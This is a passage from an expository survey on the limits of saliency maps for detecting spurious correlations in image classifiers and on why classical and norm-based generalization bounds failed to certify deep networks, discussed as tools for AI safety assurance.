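The background experiment made it possible to say what a correct map should look like. The network identified the backgrounds 97% of the time with no animal present, so it had clearly learned the wrong rule. One ground-truth mask put all the importance on the background. Of the 15 methods, 13 had an average SSIM with this mask of between 0.44 and 0.70, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. A looser mask adjusted the first one using each method's own map of the empty background. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this mask, which is less impressive because the mask was partly based on the method's own output.

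Fifty-four people acted as quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photos, the model's answers and one type of saliency map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for sale. For a sound model, the median ratings were 4 with gradients, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with integrated gradients. For a model that relied on backgrounds, they were 2, 2 and 3, respectively. Most participants noticed that the maps highlighted the wrong part of the image, but the ratings varied widely and some people still recommended the faulty model.

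Participants rejected the other faulty models more firmly. The median ratings for the model trained on wrong labels were 1, 2 and 1. But participants mostly cited the model's answers as their reason, since anyone who knows dogs can see when a breed is wrong. A model that relies on a spurious correlation usually answers correctly, so its answers are less likely to reveal the fault. Saliency maps therefore matter most for spurious correlations, the fault that left participants undecided.

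### Confirming a fault and discovering one

All of these experiments made the fault fairly easy to see. Someone who already suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can collect X-rays with the tag, ask for the saliency map of the associated class, and check whether it highlights the tag. Without that suspicion, they would have to happen to inspect images that contain the tag, then notice it among everything else the map highlights.

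Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) designed a study around this difference in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays labelled by bone age, knee X-rays and photos of dog breeds, and planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in one class of each dataset. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them to the class with the planted signal, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

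They tested three kinds of explanation: saliency maps, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a class score depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a given answer.

When the test images contained the tag, the faulty models' saliency maps highlighted it. Their structural similarity (SSIM) to an ideal mask ranged from 0.47 to 0.88 across the three datasets. But maps from normal models, which did not use the tag, scored between 0.41 and 0.81 on the same images. With plain gradients on the dog photos, the normal model's maps scored higher than the faulty model's, 0.76 against 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it. None of the saliency methods reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

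For unknown faults, the paper compared the maps of faulty and normal models on clean images and concluded that the maps gave no sign of the fault. This slightly understates the differences it measured. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the maps was only 0.32–0.42 for three of the four methods, though it was 0.64–0.75 for guided backpropagation. But a practitioner has no normal version of the model to compare with, and a map cannot highlight a tag that is missing from the picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) gives an example. A network trained on photos with a planted red patch mistook a sheep for a cow in a photo without the patch, so Grad-CAM could not reveal the patch there. The researchers found it by tracing the mistake back to an influential training photo and mapping which of that photo's pixels mattered.

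The 2022 study also included 200 users, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Only some were told that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table shows the users' median ratings on the same five-point scale.

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 3 |
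| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty model. SmoothGrad moved the median answer from "probably yes" to undecided, which is an improvement but not enough for a safety check. The only group that rejected the model had both a warning and TCAV, which requires the user to name the suspicious concept in advance.

Clinicians have shown much the same weakness. In a trial published in the medical journal *JAMA*, they diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions and chest X-rays. 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions alone, according to The Hospitalist. Without AI, they were about 73% accurate, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. An unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage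 points, or by 4.4 with explanations, according to Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data*. A deliberately biased model made them significantly less accurate, and the explanations did not prevent this.

Saliency maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of user studies, describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% when they saw an AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map. The further gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

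### Shortcuts that maps did expose

The best evidence for saliency maps comes from a fault that nobody planted. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photos. Both recognised horses well. Relevance maps for one, a neural network, highlighted the horse and rider, but those for the other, an older type of classifier, highlighted the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photos had a tag there naming their source, which people using the collection had not noticed. When the team cut the tag out, the older classifier's confidence in "horse" fell sharply. When they pasted the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari, it classified the photo as "horse" instead of "car".

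This was a real discovery, and it came from layer-wise relevance propagation, some versions of which fail the randomization test. The neural network had a fault too. Software had padded the photos to make them square, and the network recognised aeroplanes partly by their padding, which was mostly plain blue. The team were experts looking for faults, but they missed this one when they looked through maps for all 20 classes of object by hand. They found it only after a program grouped the maps of many images by similarity, which showed that the network used several distinct strategies to recognise aeroplanes.

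In medicine, researchers usually suspected a fault before they made any saliency maps. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, studied networks built the same way as several published COVID-19 detectors. The positive X-rays came from one source and the negative ones from another, so any difference between the sources would predict the diagnosis perfectly. They expected this to cause problems, and the networks did lose half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals.

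The saliency maps often highlighted arrows, image edges, shoulders and the markers that label the patient's left or right side, which suggested that the networks were using these features. The style of the markers differed between the sources. DeGrave and colleagues tested whether the markers mattered by swapping them between positive and negative images. This changed the predictions significantly more than swapping random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone area to the top edge of an image also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19.

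They also had a good argument for looking inside models instead of relying on tests at new hospitals, which is that some shortcuts work at every hospital. A network can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, and if more men than women in the data have COVID-19, it can use sex to raise its score without detecting any disease.

The case was convincing because of the swap. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* describes maps that highlighted heart-monitor wires and written annotations, and says only that these "possibly" represent shortcuts. That caution is right, because in the planted experiments normal models' maps often highlighted a tag that the models did not use.

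*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) discusses the metal tag on X-rays. The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai in New York and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network trained on images from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from them but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined New York and NIH images.

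The researchers had already begun to suspect that hospitals were the problem when they trained a network to tell the hospitals apart. It was right on more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals. Heatmaps of the network highlighted the famous metal token, which technicians place in the corner of the picture.

Removing the token would not have helped much either. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The researchers found other giveaways, such as inverted colours on the emergency department's images, only by looking through the X-rays themselves.

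### Impossibility theorems

Part of the difficulty lies in what the methods calculate, and no amount of care by the user can remove it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods with two properties that their inventors had advertised as strengths. A method is complete if its scores $\phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output at the input $x$ and its average output over some baseline inputs $X$:

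$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the features.

The problem appears even in a model with one feature. If the baseline is 0 and the input is $x = 2$, completeness requires the score to be $f(2) - f(0)$, whatever the model does between 0 and 2.

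| Model | Score at $x = 2$ | Effect of raising $x$ slightly |
|---|---|---|
| $f(x) = x/2$ | 1 | Output rises |
| $2x$ up to $x = 1$, then $3 - x$ | 1 | Output falls |
| $x$ up to $x = 1$, then 1 | 1 | None |
| $f(x) = 1$ everywhere | 0 | None |

You cannot tell from a score of 1 whether the output rises, falls or stays the same when $x$ goes up. The last two models behave identically around $x = 2$, but their scores differ. The plain gradients of the four models at $x = 2$ are ½, −1, 0 and 0, which correctly describe the effect of a small enough change in $x$.

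The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around $x$, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. Second, the class of possible models must include functions that combine any chosen behaviour near $x$ with a simple piecewise linear shape elsewhere. Moderately sized neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

Now let a user decide from the score alone which of two behaviours the model has near $x$, for example rising or falling. Call the worst-case probability of being right about a rising model the specificity, and about a falling model the sensitivity. For any complete and linear method and any way of reading the scores,

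$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives ½ + ½ = 1, so no user can be sure of doing better than a coin toss. The proof generalizes the table by showing that for any behaviour near $x$ and any score, some model has both. A model that rises near $x$ and one that falls can therefore have the same score, and any rule that uses only the score must give the same answer for both. The same argument applies to whether a model responds to a watermark at all.

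This may be a worst case. Training does not pick functions at random, so real networks might be regular enough for the scores to be informative. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing one feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all cases. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance. However, the image test measured the effect of single pixels, while a doctor wants to know about regions. The result therefore does not contradict the success of Grad-CAM on snowy backgrounds.

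Their alternative is to ask the model directly. To find out whether it responds to a feature, change the feature at random $n$ times and see whether the output ever moves by more than $\varepsilon$. If the output can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature, and the feature varies over a range $\delta$, this never raises a false alarm and catches a real dependence with probability of at least

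$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $L = 1$, five queries give about 92%. A watermark of ten pixels requires roughly 20,000 queries, because the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. That is still practical for many models, but the user must specify which pixels to change, so the method can only test suspicions the user already has.

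*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. If two features carry nearly the same information, one training run can produce a model that relies mainly on the first, and another run can produce a model that relies mainly on the second. No ranking of features by importance can then be accurate for each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every pair of features in order. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

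The two models differ, so this is hardly a defect in attribution. But an audit of one model may not apply to the next version, even if the developer changes only the random starting weights. Averaging the scores over many models, as Caraker and colleagues recommend, gives a stable answer in which such features tie. The average is less useful to someone who needs to know whether the particular model in use relies on the hospital tag.

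### Later methods and language models

Some newer methods change the image instead of colouring it in. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, compressed a photo of a face into a short code $z$ with an image-generating network. They then moved the code against the gradient of a classifier $f$ and turned it back into a photo:

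$$z_\lambda = z - \lambda \frac{\partial f}{\partial z}$$

The result is a realistic face that the classifier no longer labels as, for example, smiling, and a person can see what changed. The team also ran classifiers for other attributes on the new photo. They planted a fault in a smile classifier by adding 0.3 times the output of an arched-eyebrows classifier. The eyebrow score then moved almost in step with the smile score, and the ratio of the two changes rose from 0.01 to 0.97 in their example. This method can reveal features that the user had not thought of, but the automatic check covers only attributes that someone has a classifier for. The medical-imaging review describes a study in which 118 people without medical expertise understood such altered images better than maps from LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation.

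There is little evidence that saliency maps help people find unknown faults in language models. Adebayo and colleagues summarize experiments from 2021 on text classifiers, in which a method's success at finding a planted shortcut depended on the task, the shortcut and the dataset. *SpurLens* (2025) looks for spurious cues in language models that also accept images, but it uses object detectors instead of saliency maps. It ranks photos by how strongly a cue is present, and finds cues that make the models fail or describe objects that are not there.

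The gradient calculation has survived in another place. Researchers who study the inside of language models want to know which of a model's many internal units affect an output $m$, such as the model's preference for one answer over another. They can take a unit's activation $a$ on one prompt, replace it with its activation $a'$ from a different prompt, and measure the change in $m$. Doing this for every unit takes too many runs, so they often estimate all the changes at once from a single gradient:

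$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

Attribution patching is close to gradient times input, applied to internal units instead of pixels. Both are unreliable where the output has levelled off, so researchers sometimes use integrated gradients instead. Unlike people reading a heatmap, these researchers have a precise question, and they can check any single estimate by actually replacing the unit's activation.

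It is unclear how heavily safety work relies on these estimates. Suppose a team uses them to shortlist units and then tests each one directly. If the gradient overrates a unit, the team loses only some time, but if it wrongly gives a unit a score near zero, the team never tests that unit. A team that reports finding no dangerous mechanism in a model would therefore be relying on the estimates much more heavily than a team that reports finding one.

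## Generalization bounds that could not explain neural networks

A generalization bound covers inputs that nobody has examined, which saliency maps cannot do. Unless the training examples were unusually unrepresentative, the model's error on new inputs is at most its training error plus a number that anyone can calculate before the model is used.

Generalization bounds are attractive for safety because they would prove something about a model's behaviour on inputs that nobody has examined. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur et al., 2019) lists guarantees for safety-critical situations among the benefits of understanding generalization. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) adds that the bound would have to be numerically tight in a high-stakes application. Even a perfect bound, like a test score, would cover only inputs from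 the training distribution. It would also limit only the average error, which combines harmless mistakes with disastrous ones unless someone defines "error" to count only the disasters.

A test set already gives a guarantee of this form. Let $L_D(h)$ be the true error rate of a model $h$ and $L_S(h)$ its error rate on a sample $S$ of $m$ examples. If someone chose the model without looking at the sample, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$:

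$$P\big(|L_D(h) - L_S(h)| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

A model's error on 10,000 test images is within 1.4 percentage points of its true error with 95% confidence, whatever the model and the data. Sharper formulas give a narrower range for models that rarely err. But labelled examples are expensive, and Nagarajan notes that developers would rather train on them. A test result also doesn't explain why a model succeeds, so it is little help in predicting how the next model will do.

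### From one model to many

Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the training examples, because training chooses the model to fit them. Suppose 1,024 people each guess the results of ten coin tosses. Each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. Treating the best guesser's record as evidence of skill is the same mistake as trusting a model's training score.

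The classical solution is to ask for more. Instead of showing that the training error is accurate for one model, show that it is accurate for every model that training could have chosen, all at once. This is uniform convergence. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of models it follows from the union bound, which says that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances. Adding up Hoeffding's inequality over the whole class gives at most $2|\mathcal{H}|e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $\mathcal{H}$ satisfies

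$$|L_D(h) - L_S(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Because of the logarithm, the bound grows slowly with the number of models. With 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence, it is 2.3 percentage points for a thousand models and 3.0 for a million.

But a neural network with 1,649,402 weights, each stored in 32 bits, can take $2^{32 \times 1{,}649{,}402}$ forms. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos in ten classes, the formula caps the gap at about 1,900 percentage points. Lowering the cap to 10 points would take 1.8 billion images.

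Such bounds are also of little use against very rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes in training, a sharper version of the argument guarantees an error rate below $\varepsilon$ once $m \ge (\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$. For the failure rate in Critch's example, testing one finished model takes about five million examples. If training instead selects the model from a class of a million, the bound requires another 23 million. The bound can remove the need for a separate test set, but it requires more data than testing would.

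### Measuring the flexibility of a class

Counting the models in a class is crude, because many of them behave almost identically, and it fails when the weights can be any real numbers. Learning theorists therefore measure how flexibly a class can label a set of examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the theory with mangoes at a market. Each mango is a point in a square whose axes are colour and softness, and a simple classifier is a straight line with the good mangoes on one side.

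Three mangoes, plotted as points that do not all lie on one line, can be labeled good or bad in eight ways, and for each labeling some straight line separates the good from the bad. The class of lines is therefore said to shatter these three points. It cannot shatter any set of four points. For example, no line puts two opposite corners of a square on one side and the other two corners on the other. The VC dimension of a class, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the class can shatter, so lines in the plane have a VC dimension of 3.

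For classifiers with two labels, uniform convergence holds for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension $d$ is finite. The gap is then at most about $\sqrt{d/m}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A neural network's VC dimension grows with its number of weights. Networks used in practice are often "overparameterized", meaning they have more weights than training examples, so this bound is usually vacuous too.

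Rademacher complexity takes account of the actual inputs. Give each training input $x_i$ a random label $\sigma_i$, either $+1$ or $-1$, find the model in the class that agrees with these labels best, and average over many random labellings:

$$\hat{R}_S(\mathcal{H}) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma\left[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i h(x_i)\right]$$

For models that output $+1$ or $-1$, the true error exceeds the training error by at most the Rademacher complexity of the model class plus a term that shrinks as the number of training examples $m$ grows. A class that can fit pure noise has a complexity of 1, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

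Margin bounds came closest to solving this problem. The margin is the amount by which the score for the right answer exceeds the best score for a wrong one. If a linear classifier with weights $w$ gets all $m$ training examples right by a margin of at least $\gamma$, and the inputs have bounded length, the generalization gap is at most of the order of $\|w\|/(\gamma\sqrt{m})$. This bound does not depend on the number of weights, which could even be infinite.

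The length $\|w\|$ is known only after training, so one can prove a separate bound for weights of length up to 1, up to 2, and so on up to 100, and allow each a failure probability of $\delta/100$. In the finite-class formula, this would add only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the numerator. Theorists hoped that trained neural networks would be small by some similar measure, despite having so many weights.

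### Networks that memorized random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much generalization theory would have to change. They trained ordinary image networks on CIFAR-10, then replaced every label with a random one and trained the same networks again with the same settings. The table shows the results for networks trained without any of the usual measures against memorization.

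| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

The networks memorized the random labels almost perfectly, and training took only a little longer than with the true labels. They also memorized the labels of images whose pixels were pure noise. On ImageNet, which has over a million photos in 1,000 categories, a network memorized 95.2% of the random labels.

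A bound that depends only on the kind of network and the number of examples is the same whether the labels are true or random. Trained on random labels, Inception has a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%, so any valid bound of this kind must be at least about 90 points, however it is proved. The same bound applies when the network is trained on the true labels, where the actual gap between training and test error is 14 points. The Rademacher complexity is also close to 1, because it measures the network's ability to fit random labels.

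Zhang and colleagues ruled out two other explanations. The first was uniform stability, which measures how much the result of training can change when one example does. It does not depend on whether the labels are true, so it cannot distinguish training on true labels from training on random ones either. The second was regularization, which covers techniques such as weight decay that discourage memorization. Turning off both weight decay and random cropping of the images reduced Inception's test accuracy only from 89.05% to 85.75%, so regularization helped but did not explain why the network generalized.

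Nagarajan traces the puzzle back to the 1990s. Yet for decades the standard advice was to use fewer weights than examples, penalize complexity, or stop training before the fit became perfect. Anyone who treated this advice as a prediction would have expected very large networks to fail. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, has argued that this made statistical learning theory worse than useless for predicting the success of deep learning. He was more hopeful about theory that connects networks to features of the real world such as symmetry and locality.

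The charge is fairer as a criticism of how people used the theory than of the theorems themselves. A bound of 1,900 percentage points is compatible with a test error of 5%. Sterkenburg and colleagues state the classical lesson carefully, saying that a learning algorithm needs a simple class of models to have a *guarantee* of good generalization. An algorithm without that guarantee may still generalize well. For safety, though, the guarantee was what mattered, and classical theory provided none for large networks.

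### Ranking thousands of networks

After 2016, theorists looked for quantities that depend on the trained network and not just on its architecture. They hoped that training on true labels produces networks that are simple in some measurable way. Even if the resulting bounds were far too large, they might still rise and fall with the actual gap between training and test error. A developer could then use them to choose between two models.

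Jiang and colleagues tested this on a large scale. They varied seven training choices, such as depth, width and learning rate, with three options for each, giving $3^7 = 2{,}187$ networks for CIFAR-10. Repeats and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained each network to the same low training loss, then checked how well some 40 complexity measures ranked the networks by their true generalization gaps. A score of 1 means a measure puts every pair of networks in the right order, 0 is no better than guessing, and −1 means every pair is in the wrong order.

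A measure could score well here by accident. One that tracked depth and was otherwise random would score 0.36, because depth strongly affected the gap. The team therefore also compared networks that differed in only one choice, where the same measure would score 0.11.

| Measure | All pairs | One choice varied |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Spectral bound (multiplies the most that each layer can stretch its input) | −0.54 | −0.43 |
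| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Path norm (sums over all routes through the network) | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| A PAC-Bayes bound (averages over random changes to the weights) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Sharpness, adjusted for the size of each weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True gap with a little random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound, which comes from a well-known family of theorems, ranked about 77% of the pairs incorrectly. A developer who used it to pick the more reliable of two networks would have been wrong more often than if they had chosen at random. VC dimension failed because it is higher for deeper networks, but deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps in these experiments.

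The best measure was sharpness, which is how little one has to disturb the weights before the training error rises noticeably. When only one choice varied, the adjusted version ranked networks about as well as the true gap would with two percentage points of noise added, which is a real success but does not provide a guarantee.

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) objected that averages conceal failures, and argued that a theory of generalization is only as good as its worst prediction within the range of conditions it is supposed to cover. The paper compared 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments and looked at the worst case for each. For every measure, there was some change to the training set-up for which it was wrong every time about whether the generalization gap would grow or shrink.

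Judging the measures by their worst case is a severe standard, and the detailed results are less bleak. Most of the measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set, and those based on norms predicted the effect of changing the learning rate better than the rest. The effects of width and depth were hard to predict with any of them. But the worst case is the right standard for a safety guarantee, because the developer wants to apply the guarantee to a network that nobody has trained before.

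Dziugaite and colleagues also explained how a valid bound can track the gap even if it has nothing to do with the gap's cause. If a linear classifier decides by the sign of its score, doubling all its weights changes no prediction, so the true error stays the same, but a bound based on the length of the weights doubles. In ordinary training, the length may reflect how hard the data was to separate, in which case the bound is informative. Changing the training procedure can break that connection.

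### Bounds that grow with more data

More training data nearly always makes a network more accurate, so a sensible generalization bound should shrink as the data grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested this with five-layer networks on MNIST's handwritten digits. As the number of training examples $m$ increased, the test error fell in proportion to $m^{-0.43}$, but two prominent bounds rose at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, 16 times as much data would reduce the error to less than a third and increase the bounds more than sixfold.

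The cause was the norms that had replaced the number of weights. Fitting more examples moves the weights further from their starting values and makes the layers stretch their inputs more, so the norms grew too fast for dividing by $\sqrt{m}$ to offset. The older bounds based on the number of weights had other faults, but they do shrink with more data. The norm-based bounds behaved worst when the network updated its weights after every example, and better with larger batches. That may be why Dziugaite and colleagues found most measures reliable when the amount of data varied.

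Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether the bounds failed because they relied on uniform convergence. They considered the most favorable case, counting only the models that training actually produces from typical datasets, all of which have a tiny true error. If the bound is still vacuous for this class, no better description of which models training tends to produce can fix it.

Their main example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which point one way for the label $+1$ and the opposite way for $-1$. It also has many noise coordinates, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero and unrelated to the label. Training starts with all weights at zero and uses each example once, adding the input to the weights if its label is $+1$ and subtracting it if the label is $-1$. The signal parts reinforce one another, and although the noise parts do not, each example's noise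 leaves an identifiable trace in the weights.

With the sizes they chose for the signal and the noise, one can work out the score for an input whose label is $+1$:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new input | 4 | about 0 | about 4, correct |
| A training input | 4 | about 32 | about 36, correct |
| A training input with the sign of its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28, wrong |

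The noise in a new input matches none of the fingerprints. If there are 1,024 times as many noise coordinates as training examples, that noise typically shifts the score by about 1, which is rarely enough to reverse a score of 4. The classifier is therefore almost always right on new data.

Reversing the noise in the whole training set $S$ gives a new set $S'$, and the classifier gets every example in $S'$ wrong. But the bell curve is symmetric, so $S'$ was exactly as likely to turn up as $S$.

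Uniform convergence allows us to set aside a fraction $\delta$ of all datasets as unrepresentative. On each remaining dataset, every model in the class must have an error close to its true error. To avoid the problem, we would have to set aside $S$ or $S'$ for almost every possible $S$, which is about half of all datasets. If $\delta$ is at most ¼, we can't set aside that many, so for some $S$ both $S$ and $S'$ remain. The classifier trained on that $S$ has a true error near 0 but an error of 100% on $S'$, so the bound must be nearly 1.

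Something similar happened in a neural network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one with radius 1 and the other with radius 1.1. Its test error fell steadily with more data. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network got all of these points wrong, even when there were some 60,000 of them. Its decision boundary was simple on the whole but bent around each training example. They conjecture that deep networks in general have a simple overall shape that generalizes and many tiny irregularities that make the bound useless.

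The theorem has two limitations, both stated in the paper. It covers only two-sided bounds, which restrict how much better or worse a model can do on a sample than in reality. A safety guarantee needs to restrict only how much better the model does on the sample, but existing techniques all prove two-sided bounds or reduce to them. The theorem also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization.

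Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that one can apply the method to a different model. Choose a surrogate $Q$ that resembles the trained model $h$ but lacks its irregularities. On average over training sets, the gap splits into three parts:

$$L_D(h) - L_S(h) = [L_D(h) - L_D(Q)] + [L_D(Q) - L_S(Q)] + [L_S(Q) - L_S(h)]$$

Uniform convergence bounds the middle part, and other arguments bound the rest. In one of their examples, a linear model with more weights than data points fits noisy measurements exactly, and the surrogate is the model the same procedure would have found from noiseless measurements. They proved that uniform convergence works for the surrogate but fails for the original model. They did the same for a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's.

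This is a good answer to the claim that uniform convergence cannot contribute to an explanation. It is less useful to someone who wants a certificate, because it depends on knowing which part of the data is noise. A mathematician who constructed the example knows this, but a hospital with a folder of X-rays does not.

### Limits on every bound of a given kind

*Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) followed up the poor results in the large comparison of measures with more general theorems. These depend only on what information a bound uses, not on how it is proved. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every data distribution.

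They first considered bounds calculated from the training set, the trained model and the class it belongs to. For example, suppose a class of networks can label 10,000 photos in every possible way, and a network from that class fits all the labels in a training set that includes at most half of the photos. The network might also be right about every other photo, so that its true error is 0. But if the true labels of the other photos are unrelated to its answers, it is wrong on about half of them, which is at least a quarter of the total. The bound is the same number in both cases because it is calculated from the same network, training set and class. Since the true errors differ by at least a quarter, that number is off by at least ⅛ in one of the cases.

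The flaw affects about half of the combinations of algorithm and labelling that the proof considers, not just a few contrived cases. Because a valid bound can never be too low, it must be too high whenever the network has learned the right rule. Gastpar and colleagues believe this applies to VC, Rademacher, norm and sharpness bounds for large networks, though they acknowledge that others may classify these bounds differently.

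A bound might be tight if it could also use a full description of the learning algorithm. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model is easy to assess, because its training set is as good as a test set. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm does well on a suitable family of rules, no bound can be tight for it on all distributions.

For example, suppose the inputs are strings of three bits, and the true label is 1 if the number of 1s in certain positions is odd and 0 otherwise. The training set has two examples, 100 with the label 1 and 010 with the label 0. Two rules fit these examples. One counts only the first bit, and the other counts the first and third. Suppose the algorithm prefers rules that ignore the third bit, which lets it choose between them without more data. It makes no errors if the first rule is true, but is wrong on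 half of all inputs if the second is. The training data and the algorithm are the same in both cases, so it is impossible to calculate from them whether the algorithm has found the true rule.

In a version with 11 labels, no method can estimate the error to within 0.45 more than about 60% of the time, while a coin toss would be right 50% of the time. Some neural networks can learn these odd-or-even rules, so the result applies to at least some real training methods.

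How much this matters depends on whether one needs a bound to be uniformly tight. Gastpar and colleagues themselves point out, against their own reading, that someone with a particular trained model can calculate a bound and see whether it is small. If it is, it doesn't matter that the same bound would be useless for other data. Their definition of an overparameterized setting also requires that no algorithm could learn all the distributions under consideration from the available data. This may not describe the problems people care about, since real photos are not labeled at random.

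The theorems therefore do not rule out bounds specific to particular data, models or training methods. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound for overparameterized models state the assumption that makes it tight, either about the data or about what the algorithm cannot learn.

Many current explanations rest on the easily overlooked assumption that, among all the models that fit the data perfectly, training tends to find simple ones, and that simple models generalize. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that this relies on the authority of the classical theory, whose proofs do not cover it. The classical theorems concern the simplicity of a whole class of models, whereas the new explanations call a single model simple because it has, for example, small weights or a short description. No comparable theorem connects that kind of simplicity to good performance.

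The assumption could still be true, and the success of deep learning is some evidence that it often is. But a safety case would need evidence that it holds for the specific system. In the three-bit example, the training data cannot provide that evidence, but one new example with a 1 in the third position would show whether the assumption holds.

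## Bounds that became informative, and what they certify

The impossibility theorems do not rule out bounds that are small for one particular trained network. Since 2017, researchers have calculated such bounds for digit classifiers, then for photo classifiers, and by 2026 for a language model with four billion weights. Most of these bounds replace the number of weights with the length of the shortest description researchers can find for the network.

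### How a short description limits the gap

The finite-class formula gives every model the same share of the allowed failure probability $\delta$. The shares can also be unequal, provided someone fixes them before seeing the training data. Choose a code that writes each possible model as a string of bits, in such a way that no string is the beginning of another. If $C$ is the length of a model's string, the values of $2^{-C}$ for all the models add up to at most 1, so each model can have the share $\delta\,2^{-C}$. Setting the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, $e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$, equal to this share and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives a bound that holds for all models at once with probability at least $1-\delta$:

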